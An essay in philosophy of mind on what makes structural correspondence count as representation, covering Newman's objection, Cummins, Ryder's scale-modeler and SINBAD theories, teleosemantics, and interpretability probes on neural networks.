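# What makes structural features of a model or internal state representational

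## Structural correspondence, and why it is not enough for representation

A representation stands for something else, as a portrait stands for its sitter. A structural representation does this by having parts whose relations to one another match the relations among the parts of the thing it represents. Maps and scale models are familiar examples. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that brains also contain structural representations, which the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls "an emerging consensus" in the study of cognition (quoted in Artiga 2026). Some researchers now apply the same idea to artificial neural networks.

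A scale model of an aeroplane has a shape and a pattern of densities. Its shape represents the shape of the plane, but its densities represent nothing. As Ryder (2006) points out in *On thinking of kinds*, this would be true even if the densities happened to match those of the real plane exactly. Similarly, a black-and-white television does not correctly represent the colour of a zebra, even though the colours match.

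The model plane raises three questions. Which of its many relations represent anything? Do those relations represent this plane, every plane of the type, or anything with the same outline? And what makes a difference between the model and the plane an error? A stray lump on the wing is an error, but a tail that weighs too little is not, at least in a model of this kind. The maker of a toy can answer these questions. But nobody made the patterns of activity in a brain for a purpose, and training a neural network doesn't produce a list of what its patterns match.

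Philosophers use "vehicle" for the concrete item that does the representing, such as the moulded plastic, the inked paper or the pattern of firing neurons. What the vehicle represents is its content, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the term. The difference is easiest to see in mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, someone sees crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is some state of the person's brain, and the content is a cat, although the object seen is newspaper. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* also separates the question of why something has content at all from why it has one content and not another. The puzzle about the aeroplane's densities is of the first kind. Ryder illustrates the second with a map of Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, that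 happens to fit Blow-me-down, Newfoundland, equally well.

### Structure, isomorphism and homomorphism

A collection of things has no structure until someone specifies a relation among its members. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, illustrates this with a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who know each other, the drawing and the group have the same structure, even though the dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

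Ryder gives the standard definition. Let S1 be a structure whose elements stand in a two-place relation R1, and let S2 be another. S1 is isomorphic to S2 if there are a relation R2 on S2 and a one-to-one function f, which assigns each element of S1 its own element of S2 and leaves none over, such that for all x and y in S1:

xR1y if and only if f(x)R2f(y)

The "if and only if" means that every acquaintance appears as a line and every line corresponds to an acquaintance. The definition extends to relations among three or more things. R1 and R2 can be different relations. On an ocean chart, as Facchin notes, deeper water appears as darker blue, so "darker than" on the paper matches "deeper than" in the sea.

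Isomorphism is often too strict. Maley's *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* considers a thermometer whose liquid rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps as the temperature goes from 0 to 100 °C. The column has 101 possible heights, but there are far more temperatures than that, so they can't be paired one to one. There is still a homomorphism from temperatures to heights, a mapping that can send many elements to one and need only preserve the relation in one direction. If one temperature is no higher than another, the first height is no taller than the second. The converse fails, since 20.3 °C and 20.6 °C can share a height. The smallest difference the column can show is its resolution. Morgan's *Representations gone mental* (2013) observes that a homomorphism may also leave some elements of the second structure without a partner, so it suits vehicles that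 are imperfect copies. "Structural correspondence" covers both isomorphism and homomorphism.

### Reasoning by way of a model

In 1991, the philosopher Chris Swoyer gave the most general account of why such a correspondence is useful. On his account, it lets a person reason about one thing by examining another. An example that Shea (2013) uses for a different purpose in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* shows how this works. At a music class, parents and children sit in a circle, each child with its own parent. Someone who can't see the parents can still work out who sits to the left of parent A by finding A's child, looking at the next child to the left, and identifying that child's parent.

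The function I takes each child to its parent, f takes each child to the next child on the left, and g takes each parent to the next parent on the left. For every child x, I(f(x)) = g(I(x)), so stepping left and then crossing over to the parents gives the same result as crossing over and then stepping left. The detour works because this equation makes the unknown g(A) equal to I(f(I⁻¹(A))), which a person can work out among the children, given the list of who belongs to whom. If one family had changed seats halfway, the equation would fail at that point and so would the inference.

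Ryder distinguishes two uses of a model. In predictive use, it fills in missing information. For example, someone who has never seen the left wing of the *Spirit of St. Louis* can look at the left wing of a model of the plane. In directive use, it guides action, as when builders follow an architect's model. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting on any of them. Morgan quotes this proposal and also takes from Craik the point that a model need not look like what it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, did not look like a tide but worked in the same way in the respects that mattered.

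### Why a match comes nearly free

Suppose a system has four internal states, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and strong connections link 1 with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. Suppose also that a road runs through four towns, A, B, C and D, in that order. Do the states correspond to the towns?

Correspondence looks like a strict requirement in this example, because only two of the 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to pair each state with a town of its own preserve the chain. State 1 has only one neighbour, so it must go with a town at an end of the road, A or D, and that choice determines the rest. One pairing runs forwards (1 with A, 2 with B, 3 with C, 4 with D) and the other runs backwards. If the connections are replaced with a relation that has a direction, such as "fires before", and this is matched with "west of", only one pairing preserves the structure.

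Suppose the theorist can choose the internal relation as well. One of the failed pairings matches 1 with B, 2 with D, 3 with A and 4 with C. The theorist can call two states "kin" if they are 3 and 1, 1 and 4, or 4 and 2, and in no other case. Kin states now go with neighbouring towns and other states do not, so the pairing satisfies Ryder's formula. For any pairing f, the theorist can define R1 to hold between two states exactly when f sends them to neighbouring towns, so all 24 pairings can be made to succeed. The towns need not form a chain either. Four states form six pairs, which allows 2⁶ = 64 symmetrical relations among them, enough to match a ring road, a hub with three spokes, or any other road map of four towns. Maley does the same with the thermometer, sending 0 °C to 12 centimetres, 1 °C to 44 and 2 °C to 5, then inventing an order in which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5.

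Newman raised this difficulty against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. Newman replied that this amounts to knowing only that there is some relation under which the world has structure W. But any collection with the right number of members can be organised to have structure W, so Russell's view would imply that we know only how many things the external world contains.

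The usual reply, which Newman had already considered, is that only some relations count. One might exclude "fictitious" relations, such as "kin", whose only property is that they hold between the things they hold between, but this achieves little. Newman takes four events named a, α, β and γ and looks for a relation that joins a to each of the others and joins no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation, and it is trivial but not fictitious. The reply therefore has to distinguish important relations from trivial ones. Newman saw no possible criterion for this, because Russell had given up all knowledge of the relations except which things they relate.

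A theorist of representation is better placed than Russell was, because brains and networks can be inspected. An investigator can name a physical relation in advance, such as strength of connection, and then find out whether it matches anything. As Shea points out, it is trivial that *some* function on the vehicles corresponds to a given function on the things in the world, since one always does when there are as many vehicles as things. Asking whether a particular function on the vehicles corresponds to a particular function on those things is demanding, and the answer is usually no.

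Requiring relations to be natural still does not settle which natural relations represent. The density of a scale model is as natural as its shape. In one of Shea's examples, naturalness does not even seem to be what fixes content. Honeybees dance to direct others to nectar. Suppose one, two, three, four and five waggles correspond to nectar at 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 metres, so that the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. A scrambled code pairs the same dances with 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 metres. On the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory, the content of a dance depends on the responses that helped the bees' ancestors to survive. If the bees had flown the scrambled distances and found nectar there often enough, the scrambled code would have given the dances their content. Tidiness is not what makes the first code the one the bees use, although it does let that code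 extend to new cases (six waggles would mean 50 metres), which the scrambled list does not.

### The case for resemblance

Some philosophers base content on resemblance. The simplest version, on which a representation shares the properties of what it represents, fails because a mental image of an orange is not orange. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie are among those who appeal instead to second-order resemblance, a likeness in the relations among parts rather than in the properties of the parts themselves. This is the same thing as structural correspondence. Nelson Goodman objected that resemblance, unlike representation, runs both ways and that everything resembles itself. A portrait represents a duke, for example, but the duke does not represent the portrait. As Morgan notes, a homomorphism need not run both ways, which answers the first objection, but the second remains because every structure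 maps onto itself.

Robert Cummins has made the strongest case, which starts from mistakes. In *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996), he imagines a chess program that looks a few moves ahead. At one step it needs to represent P2, the position those moves would produce. Instead, it builds a table of squares and pieces that represents another position, P3, which is a stalemate. The program therefore evaluates the moves as leading to stalemate and rejects them. Cummins calls what the program needed to represent (P2) the target and what the table represents (P3) its content. The error is the mismatch between target and content.

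If the table's content depended on what the program uses it for, the table would represent P2, because the program treats it as a description of P2. The blunder would then have no explanation. Cummins therefore argues that a representation's content must be intrinsic to it, independent of its use and causal role in the system. Structure is the natural candidate for something intrinsic that could still guide behaviour. A floor plan is helpful in an unfamiliar building because of how its lines are arranged, whatever anyone does with it.

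*Representation and unexploited content*, which Cummins co-wrote, adds that a representation can have content that its owner cannot yet exploit. Someone who has used a road map only to read off distances may later learn to see from it which towns a flood would cut off. It is natural to say that the map contained this information all along and that only the reader's skill changed. This is hard to reconcile with a theory on which content comes from use.

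These are good arguments for distinguishing what a vehicle represents from what its user needs it to represent, but they do not show that resemblance alone can determine the content. Millikan (2000), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, explains that for Cummins a representation represents equally everything to which it is isomorphic. Cummins can accept this because the target picks out the thing that matters on a given occasion. But there is a problem before any target is considered. A map of Chicago is a piece of paper with indefinitely many parts and relations, and nothing about the paper settles which of them to compare with the streets. Likewise, the chess table matches P3 on one reading, but for any other position there is a reading on which it matches that position instead. Until something settles the reading, the table lacks the definite content that the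 argument from error requires. This is Newman's objection again, and it looks decisive against correspondence alone.

Structural correspondences are everywhere, and most defenders of structural representation accept that having one is not enough to make something a representation. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, reports that theorists rarely take a correspondence to be sufficient for this or for fixing a representation's content. In Morgan's example, a subway map may match the wiring of some group of neurons in a passenger's head, but it does not represent them. A rock that happens to have the shape of the *Spirit of St. Louis* does not represent an aeroplane, and a piece of wallpaper indistinguishable from a map of Oconomowoc is not a map.

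Theorists disagree about what representation requires beyond structural correspondence. Ryder argues that a model represents what it has the function of matching, and that it can get this function from the process that built it, even if the builder is a machine. O'Brien and Opie add interpretation, by which they mean a change in how the system is disposed to behave towards the things represented. The psychologist Randy Gallistel's account, as Morgan describes it, requires that causal influence from the world sustain the correspondence and that the correspondence then guide behaviour. The most popular addition, judging from the ten works Artiga lists, is that the system must exploit the correspondence, meaning that its processing depends on the correspondence and succeeds because of it.

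### Activation space, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit combines the numbers it receives from the previous layer into a single number, its activation, and passes it on. A large language model is a network that learns from text to produce text. Experimenters can read every activation exactly, so the vehicles are easier to examine than those in a brain. They can also compare a vast number of relations among the activations, which makes Newman's problem a practical one.

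Activation space describes a layer's activity geometrically, with each unit's activation as a position along its own axis. A layer with two units has a plane of possible states, and a layer with n units has an n-dimensional space, in which each pattern of activity is a single point. One point can be nearer to a second than to a third, or lie between them, and these relations can match relations elsewhere. Williams mentions the old finding that language models assign words with similar meanings to nearby points, so that "country", "town" and "city" form one cluster and "income", "payment" and "costs" form another at some distance from it.

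A probe is a second, much simpler model that researchers train to predict a property from the activations, such as the position along the road of the town a sentence mentions. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it can find a property only if the property varies steadily along some direction in the space. This limits in advance which relations count, as the reply to Newman recommends, but the limit is weak when a layer has many units relative to the number of examples. If a layer has three units and the four towns produce four points that do not lie in one plane, a linear probe can place the towns along a line in any of the 24 possible orders, including the wrong ones. Layers in language models have thousands of units, so the same problem can arise with thousands of towns. Researchers therefore train a probe on some examples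 and score it on others, which it can get right only if the pattern extends beyond the training examples.

Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the property can be read from the activations. An intervention can test whether the network depends on it. The experimenter changes the activations at one layer, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original. Suppose a network is answering a question about the neighbours of town B, and the experimenter replaces the pattern for B with the pattern for D. If the answer changes from "A and C" to "C", the later layers depend on the pattern. If it stays the same, either the network also holds the information elsewhere, or the answer does not depend on the correspondence the probe found.

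## How a model-building process fixes what its models represent

A model's structure does not settle which of its relations count or what to compare them with, so Ryder looks to how the model came about. A model plane can reasonably be called a model of the plane that the modeller copied, whether directly or from photographs. Ryder calls that plane the template. But people who copy a plane usually also intend to copy it, so it is hard to tell whether the copying or the intention determines what the model represents. Ryder therefore imagines a machine that copies things without any intention about which things it copies.

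### The automatic scale modeler

An object goes into the machine through an input door. The machine makes a mould of the object, shrinks the mould, injects a plastic that hardens inside it, then breaks the mould and ejects a small model. If a hat goes in, a little plastic hat comes out.

The mould touches only the outside of the hat, so it takes on the hat's outer shape and nothing of its weight or colour. Shrinking then multiplies every distance by the same fraction, k. If f takes each point on the hat's surface to the point on the model that it shapes, and d is the distance between two points, then

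d(f(x), f(y)) = k × d(x, y)

With k = 1/50, a 14-metre wing becomes 28 centimetres long. If two points on the original are further apart than another two, the matching points on the model are too, so copying preserves the relation "further apart than". The model's colour and density come from the plastic in the tank, which is the same for every original.

Ryder's conference paper *Teleosemantics and Swampman* uses the hat to separate two facts that fix what the model represents. The template determines that the model is of this hat and not another of the same shape. The machine's design principles determine which relations of the hat the machine should copy, and which relations of the model it should use to copy them. In this machine both sets of relations are spatial, so the model represents the shape of that brown hat.

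The process also fixes which part of the model corresponds to which part of the object. In Ryder's terms, the whole model represents the plane, while the model's left wingtip "stands in for" the plane's left wingtip. Distances alone could not fix this pairing because a plane is symmetrical. Pairing the model's left wingtip with the plane's right wingtip, and swapping all the other parts to match, would preserve the distances just as well. The four towns on a road had the same problem, since the chain of states fitted them forwards and backwards. For the model plane, the causal history fixes the pairing, because the plane's left wingtip shaped the part of the mould that shaped the model's left wingtip.

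This is an answer to Newman's objection. The theorist invented the relation "kin" after seeing the pairing, to make the pairing work. Here the builder chooses the relations first, and the machine then produces the object and the pairing, so the match can fail, for example if a wing comes out bent.

### What the design principles select

The builder designed the machine so that the spatial relations of its input produce matching spatial relations in its output. A different machine might measure a plane's density at each point and spray darker paint on the model where the plane is denser. The colours of its models would then represent the planes' densities, much as the blues on an ocean chart represent depths, but the models' own densities would still represent nothing.

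Even if the original machine's model happens to match the plane's densities, it does not represent them. Ryder explains that this is because the machine's design does not produce the match. The model would have been the same if the plane had carried a heavier engine of the same shape.

A relation in the model can depend on the object without representing anything about it. Suppose the thick parts of a model cool more slowly than the thin parts and set denser. The densities of every model would vary with the thickness of the object, and someone could estimate the thickness of a fuselage by weighing slices of its model. On Ryder's account, the densities would carry information about thickness without representing it, because they would be a side effect of cooling that the builder never aimed at. Another of Ryder's papers, *The brain as a model-making machine*, treats a tyre gauge in the same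 way. In the right conditions, the gauge's reading also carries information about the temperature or volume of the air in the tyre, but it represents only the pressure.

The same reasoning applies to mismatches. If the machine makes a white model of a brown hat, the model is not in error about the colour, because copying colour is not one of the machine's functions. If the machine also had a stage for painting each model to match its original, a white model of the brown hat would be a mistake. Two models can therefore be physically identical even though one is wrong about the hat's colour and the other represents no colour at all. Similarly, a grey apple is not a mistake in a black-and-white photograph, but it may be one in a colour photograph.

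Ryder says the machine copies spatial relations, but this description of its design principles doesn't specify which ones. The mould never reaches the inside of the plane, so the model is solid plastic where the cabin ought to be. That plastic is an error if the machine should copy all spatial relations, but it represents nothing if the machine should copy only the outer shape. Size raises a similar question. The machine must copy the proportions between distances rather than the distances themselves, or every model would misrepresent the size of its original. The builder of an artefact can settle such questions by saying what the machine is for, but a brain has no builder.

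### How a model gets a function of its own

The machine's general function is to produce a match for whatever it takes in. Ryder imagines someone letting it wander and copy whatever it finds. If it finds the *Spirit of St. Louis*, it makes a model of that plane, although nobody built it to copy that plane or intended such a model to exist.

The general function supplies the rule that, for any object O that goes in, what comes out should match O in shape. The causal history supplies only the fact that O was, on this occasion, the *Spirit of St. Louis*. Together they give the model its inherited function, which is to match the *Spirit of St. Louis* in shape. Ryder admits that this stretches the ordinary notion of function, since we normally say that a thing has the function of doing something, and a model plane only has to be a certain way. For the argument, it matters that the model can fail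 to meet this standard. Ryder thinks this is probably a case of what Millikan calls a derived function, but does not rest the argument on her broader theory. The central idea was already in Ryder's doctoral dissertation, *Neurosemantics* (2002), which describes a general class of machines that build models by interacting with their surroundings.

So nobody can tell what one of these models represents just by examining it. If two planes from the same factory have exactly the same shape, their models will too, but each model will represent only the plane that went into the machine to produce it. The map that fits both Oconomowoc and Blow-me-down is similar. If the mapmaker surveyed Oconomowoc and drew one street a block too far north, the map is wrong, even if Blow-me-down has a street in exactly that place.

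The scale modeler therefore models individuals, not types. A machine that modeled types would need a different general function, such as taking in many planes and copying only what they have in common.

The rock shaped like the *Spirit of St. Louis* does not represent the plane because it has neither a template nor design principles behind it. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* adds a harder case, in which the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis Presley. The machine has the right general function, but Elvis never went into it, so the blob does not represent him. A template must also shape the model by the route the design specifies, so it is not enough for an object to have affected the model. If a rock falls in through the output door and leaves a lump on a model of the *Spirit of St. Louis*, Ryder counts the result as an imperfect model of the plane, not a model of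 the rock.

A human modeller's intentions can conflict with what they copy. Suppose someone means to build a model of the Wright biplane and copies the *Spirit of St. Louis* by mistake. Ryder says only that there are considerations on both sides. If the intention decides what the model represents, it is a very bad model of the Wright biplane, with only one pair of wings for a start, but if the copying decides, it is a good model of the wrong plane. Cummins's distinction between target and content helps, since the biplane was the target and the *Spirit of St. Louis* is what the model does represent. That seems right to me if the modeller copied carefully, but it is much less clear if they glanced once at the wrong photograph and did the rest from memory of the biplane, because both planes then shaped the model. The wandering machine avoids the problem because it has no intentions that could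 conflict with what it copies.

### Is the function doing any work?

If causal history determines which object is represented, the function may seem unnecessary. The psychologist Marius Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, makes this objection to SINBAD, Ryder's theory of how brain cells learn. A cell that learned to respond to one kind of thing could have learned to respond to another if its initial connections had been different, and it would have been just as useful for prediction. Usher concludes that the function of making predictions can't explain why the cell represents one kind and not the other, and that the cell represents what it interacted with while it was learning. Likewise, the scale modeler performs its function equally well whether a hat or a plane is put into it.

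Usher is right that the general function does not pick out the object, but Ryder's account does not require it to do so alone. The function explains why the model's densities are irrelevant and why a lump on the wing is an error. History explains neither. The lump has a history just as the wing does, so history can't explain why the lump is an error.

Usher would explain error with statistics instead. On Usher's account, a brain state represents a thing if that thing can cause it and if the state carries more information about that thing than about anything else. The state misrepresents when something else causes it. This is a serious alternative for a cell that responds thousands of times. A scale model doesn't respond to anything once it has left the machine, so the statistics would have to come from the other models the machine makes. Across many models, shape would vary with the object's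 shape and colour would not, which is the right result. But if thick parts cool slowly, density would also vary with thickness, and the statistics alone would not show that this is a side effect.

Usher also objects that content fixed by history can be out of date, and describes cells in monkeys' brains that first responded to cats and later, after the task had changed, to animals with long legs. If a cell represents whatever it has mostly responded to in the past, these cells should still represent cats. Ryder's later version of the theory avoids this result because it counts as a cell's template only what explains the cell's present success. Similarly, if someone melts down a model hat and uses the plastic for a model plane, the hat is part of the plastic's history but not the template for its present shape. Usher anticipates a reply of this sort and takes it to concede that present performance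 fixes content. This is partly right, since the present structure determines which part of the history matters. But when the present structure fits two objects equally well, only the history can determine which one it represents.

### Accidental models

Some people find the dependence on history hard to accept. A hiker who finds a rock shaped like a house could use it to work out correctly where the back door is. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* accepts this, but calls the rock's accuracy a fluke and allows the rock only a "pragmatic" kind of content that depends on how someone applies it. If the rock fits two houses equally well, there is no reason to say it is about one of them. If it fits the house badly, it could as easily be an accurate model of some other house. A template gives us a reason to call a model a poor model of one house rather than a good model of another.

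In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the AI researcher Abram Demski asks whether "1+1=2" would mean anything if drifting particles of gas spelled it out. Demski distinguishes historical optimization, where a process actually shaped a thing towards a goal, from structural optimization, where the thing only looks as if it had been shaped that way. Only the structural version would give the gas's equation meaning. Demski treats the choice between the two as largely open.

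In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, a 2024 discussion with Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen, John Wentworth proposes a way to define the structural version. He says we can treat a thing as optimized for a goal if its shortest description has the form "whatever scores highest on this goal, within these limits" and is much shorter than any description that does not mention a goal. Petersen's test case is a pile of driftwood that washed up by chance but whose pieces fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps. Wentworth accepts that the pieces in the pile are supposed to fit together, and that this becomes less true as they drift apart. Petersen worries that the laws of physics and the starting conditions might give an even shorter description of everything, including rocks.

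Under Wentworth's proposal, the plane-shaped rock might have a function, since "the shape that best matches the *Spirit of St. Louis*" is a short description of a complicated object. But the proposal can't determine which of two planes with exactly the same shape a model represents, or whether it represents Oconomowoc or Blow-me-down, because either would shorten the description by about the same amount. So I think the historical version is better for models of particular things.

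### Models whose parts are variables

A model plane is a static model. Its parts have fixed positions, as do the parts of the plane they stand in for, and the relation to preserve is "further apart than". In a dynamic model, the parts are variables, and the model copies how variables in the world change together. Ryder's first example is a weather model, in which each element corresponds to a position in the atmosphere and can take values such as rain, snow or clear sky. A combination of values should be possible in the model if and only if the corresponding combination is possible in the world.

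An orrery is a clockwork model of the solar system. Venus goes round the Sun about 13 times while the Earth goes round 8 times, so a good orrery has gears that turn Venus's arm 13/8 as far as the Earth's. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* explains that someone who knows where the Earth will be in two months can turn the model Earth to that position and see where Venus ends up. In two months the Earth moves about 60 degrees, so Venus moves about 60 × 13/8 = 97.5 degrees.

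An orrery can be wrong in two ways. If its gears have the wrong ratio, it misrepresents how the planets move relative to each other. If the gears are right but someone sets the arms to the wrong date, only the planets' present positions are wrong. A static model doesn't have these two kinds of error. Dynamic models also have structure that represents nothing. Many orreries space the planets for convenience and make them far too large, but these aren't errors because the spacing and size aren't meant to represent anything.

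The paper's main example is a kitchen sink with two knobs. The variables are the positions of the knobs, which knob is hot, the rate of flow at the tap and the temperature of the water. Suppose each step on a knob adds one litre a minute, the hot water is at 60 °C and the cold water is at 10 °C. If h and c are the settings of the hot and cold knobs, then

flow = h + c

temperature = (60h + 10c) / (h + c)

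In predictive use, setting the hot knob to 2 and the cold knob to 3 in the model gives a flow of 5 litres a minute and a temperature of (120 + 30) / 5 = 30 °C, without anyone having to test the water. In directive use, someone who wants 5 litres a minute at 40 °C fixes those two values and solves for the knob settings. The only solution is h = 3 and c = 2, since (180 + 20) / 5 = 40. Someone can also use the model to work out which knob is hot. If the left knob is at 2, the right knob is at 3 and the water comes out at 30 °C, the left knob must be the hot one, because the other arrangement would give 40 °C.

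The template for a dynamic model is a regularity. To build a model of the sink, a machine might record many knob settings and the resulting flows and temperatures, then adjust its own connections until they reproduced the pattern. Its design principles would determine which variables it recorded and what kind of pattern it could copy. A machine that could copy only links between pairs of variables would model this sink poorly, because the hot knob's effect on temperature depends on the cold knob's position.

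### Maps as the products of a causal process

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, call any causal process that produces a map from a territory a "cartographic process". For example, photographs, surveyors and computers turn the streets of New York, the territory, into a street map. A digital thermometer is a simpler case, in which the territory is the average energy of the air molecules and the map is the number on the display. A map matches its territory if questions about the territory can be translated into questions about the map whose answers reliably predict the answers about the territory. For a street map, these include questions about distance and which streets connect.

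Like Ryder's account, this one explains the match by the process that produced it, does not require a person to have any particular territory in mind, and allows a map to leave out nearly everything. One advantage of the causal description is that it makes accuracy a matter of degree that someone can measure question by question. Another is that it suits dynamic models, because the questions can be about what would happen if, for example, someone turned the hot knob and left the cold one alone.

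The causal description lacks a standard for what the map ought to match. In the machine whose thick parts cool slowly, questions about thickness translate into questions about density, and the answers are reliable, so density counts as part of the map. This lack of a standard matters even more when a process fails in the same way every time. If the scale modeler could never copy deep holes, the causal description would imply only that its models can't be used to answer questions about deep holes, whereas for Ryder a model with a hole missing is wrong. Someone could restore Ryder's verdict by listing in advance the questions that the map should cover, but that list is itself a standard that the causal process doesn't supply.

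In their dialogue, Kumar and colleagues regard such a standard as essential to representation. Kumar holds that content is supposed to track what it represents, so it can be wrong and someone can correct it. Kumar also holds that a thing that just is the way it is would not represent anything. Wentworth and Petersen later argued, in *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, that most research on what the internal states of neural networks represent does not address the problem of misrepresentation.

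Adding a standard for what should match what still does not settle which side is the map. A room does not represent the dial on its thermostat, even though the thermostat makes the room's temperature match the dial's setting, which in causal terms makes the room a map of the dial. The room is also supposed to match the dial, and the dial's setting shapes the room's temperature by design, just as a template shapes a model. Similarly, an architect's model represents the building and not the other way round, even though the builders copy the model and the finished building should match it. If the template and the design principles were sufficient, they would give the wrong answer in both cases. In *Models in the Brain*, a book outline, Ryder adds that a structure must have an appropriate use, such as filling in missing information, guiding action or exploring possibilities. People use the architect's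 model to guide the building work, but nobody uses the room's temperature to find out the dial's setting.

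## Brains that learn: design principles without a designer

A chess player can work out, without looking at a board, that a bishop on a white square will never reach a black one. On Ryder's view, the player has an internal model whose function is to match the rules. Brains have no designer to give them such functions, so philosophers usually explain the functions by natural selection. But natural selection did not give anyone a model of chess. Ryder points out that people learn the game, so learning must be able to give a model its function.

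Teleosemantic theories base content on biological function. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits Ruth Millikan's 1984 book with the first full version. Most of these theories equate a trait's function with the effect that led selection to favour it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped hearts to spread, so only pumping is a function. A damaged heart that can't pump still has this function, because the function depends on what earlier hearts did. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, applies this to a type of visual cell that spread because it responded to edges. If one of these cells responds to a bright flash instead, it wrongly represents an edge, since responding to flashes did nothing to spread the type.

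This explanation works for cells whose connections are inborn. But people also represent things that played no part in human evolution, such as traffic lights and television celebrities. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, call this the problem of novel contents.

### Evolution designs the machine and learning runs it

Ryder's solution has two stages, as with the automatic scale modeler. The first is the design of a machine that builds models. An engineer designed the scale modeler, and natural selection designed the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain. In the second stage, which for the cortex is learning, the machine runs and uses whatever it encounters as the template for a particular model. The cortex can therefore model chess even though chess played no part in its evolution, just as the scale modeler can model a hat even if its engineer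 never considered hats.

No engineer designed the cortex, so we have to infer its design principles from how its learning mechanism responds to regularities in the world and which of the mechanism's effects helped it spread through natural selection. Both are empirical questions, and a mistake about either would lead to mistakes about what brain cells represent.

### Is learning itself a kind of selection?

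Fred Dretske and David Papineau argued more directly that if functions come from selection, and trial-and-error learning selects some behaviours over others, then learning can create functions without evolution. Garson and Papineau apply this idea to a rat in a new cage that contains edible red things and inedible blue things. One brain cell responds to red and another to blue, and each connects to a third cell that makes the rat eat. Biting red things is rewarded with food, so the red cell's connection survives, while the blue cell's connection disappears because biting blue things brings no reward. The red cell's connection survived because it made the rat eat when there was food, so doing that is now its function. Its activity therefore represents something edible, or, on a version of the theory that Karen Neander favours, something red.

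There is some evidence that brains learn this way. An unexpected reward makes certain midbrain cells release dopamine, a chemical signal, and one plausible hypothesis is that the dopamine strengthens whichever connections were active just before.

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, accepts that some learning processes are selection processes but argues that many are not. One obstacle is that selection normally involves copying, and connections in the brain survive or disappear without making copies of themselves. Kingsbury objects that if survival alone were enough to give a trait a function, the hardness of a rock on a beach would have one, since hard rocks outlast soft ones. Garson and Papineau reply that rocks do not compete, because one rock's erosion makes no difference to its neighbours, whereas one connection's survival can make another's less likely. This reply makes functions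 depend on what counts as a population. Critics have since attacked that dependence, and Garson (2024) defends it in *Functions and Populations*.

Ryder's simpler objection is that people can learn to represent new things just by observing them. Someone who watches enough chess will pick up how the knight moves even if nobody rewards or punishes their guesses. Garson and Papineau concede something similar about associative learning. If a dog hears a bell before each meal, the cells that respond to the bell become connected to the cells that respond to food because they were active together, whatever the consequences. No useful effect explains why the connection persists, so it did not get its function from selection within the dog's lifetime.

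For these cases Garson and Papineau turn to Millikan's derived functions, which Ryder's inherited functions resemble. Millikan's standard example is a chameleon. She assumes that the mechanism that changes its skin colour has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, and that this hides the animal. On that assumption, if a chameleon sits on a shade of yellow that no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin will turn that shade. The new colour has the function of hiding the chameleon against that yellow, although no ancestor's skin ever did so.

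Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the rule exactly. A product has effect F2 as a derived function if three conditions hold:

- its producer has both F1 and F2 as functions
- the producer achieves F2 by first achieving F1
- the producer made the product in roughly the normal way.

For the chameleon, F1 is turning the skin the colour of the background and F2 is hiding the animal. For a learning mechanism, F1 might be forming a concept of whatever the person has just come across, and F2 might be collecting information about it. Someone who hears about democracy for the first time would then acquire a concept whose function is to collect information about democracy. Roloff concludes that the problem of novel contents disappears.

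A general function can still leave the content vague. The dog's learning mechanism has the function of representing regularities in its surroundings. But the bell comes before food, before the sound of a tin opening, and before a person bending down. To settle which of these the new connection represents, the account has to specify what kind of regularity the mechanism should copy. Ryder's theory of the cortex is an attempt to do this.

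### A learning rule as a design principle

SINBAD (Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites) is a theory of how pyramidal cells learn. These cells make up 70% to 80% of the neurons in the cortex. Each one receives signals, typically from thousands of other neurons, through branching structures called dendrites. A cell might have five main dendrites. Each combines its inputs into a level of activity and passes that on to the cell body, and the cell's output depends on these contributions.

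The proposed learning rule is that each main dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much as the others. With five dendrites, each should settle at a fifth of the total. In general, if the n dendrites contribute a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, each contribution should move towards

(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

Ryder describes the dendrites as trying to match each other, but stresses that this is only a brute causal tendency.

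Suppose a cell has two dendrites, A and B. A receives a signal from a detector for green balls, and B receives one from a detector for whistles. If a whistle sounds while a green ball is in view, each dendrite might contribute 40 units to an output of 80. The shares are equal, so neither dendrite changes its connections. If a green ball then appears without a whistle, A contributes 40 units and B contributes none, although equal shares would be 20 each. A therefore weakens its connection to the ball detector. B would strengthen any active connection, but none of its connections is active. Green balls and whistles are unrelated, so no adjustment will keep the shares equal for long.

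A could also receive input from a beak detector, and B from a feather detector. Beaks and feathers usually appear together, so these connections repeatedly produce equal shares, and the rule strengthens them. The connections for green balls and whistles fade to nothing. The cell ends up responding to birds, although none of its inputs comes from a bird detector.

A cell could also satisfy the rule by never firing, since two silent dendrites contribute equally. Ryder's theory deals with this by adding that an inactive cell grows its dendrites in search of new inputs, and eventually degenerates if it finds no correlation among them.

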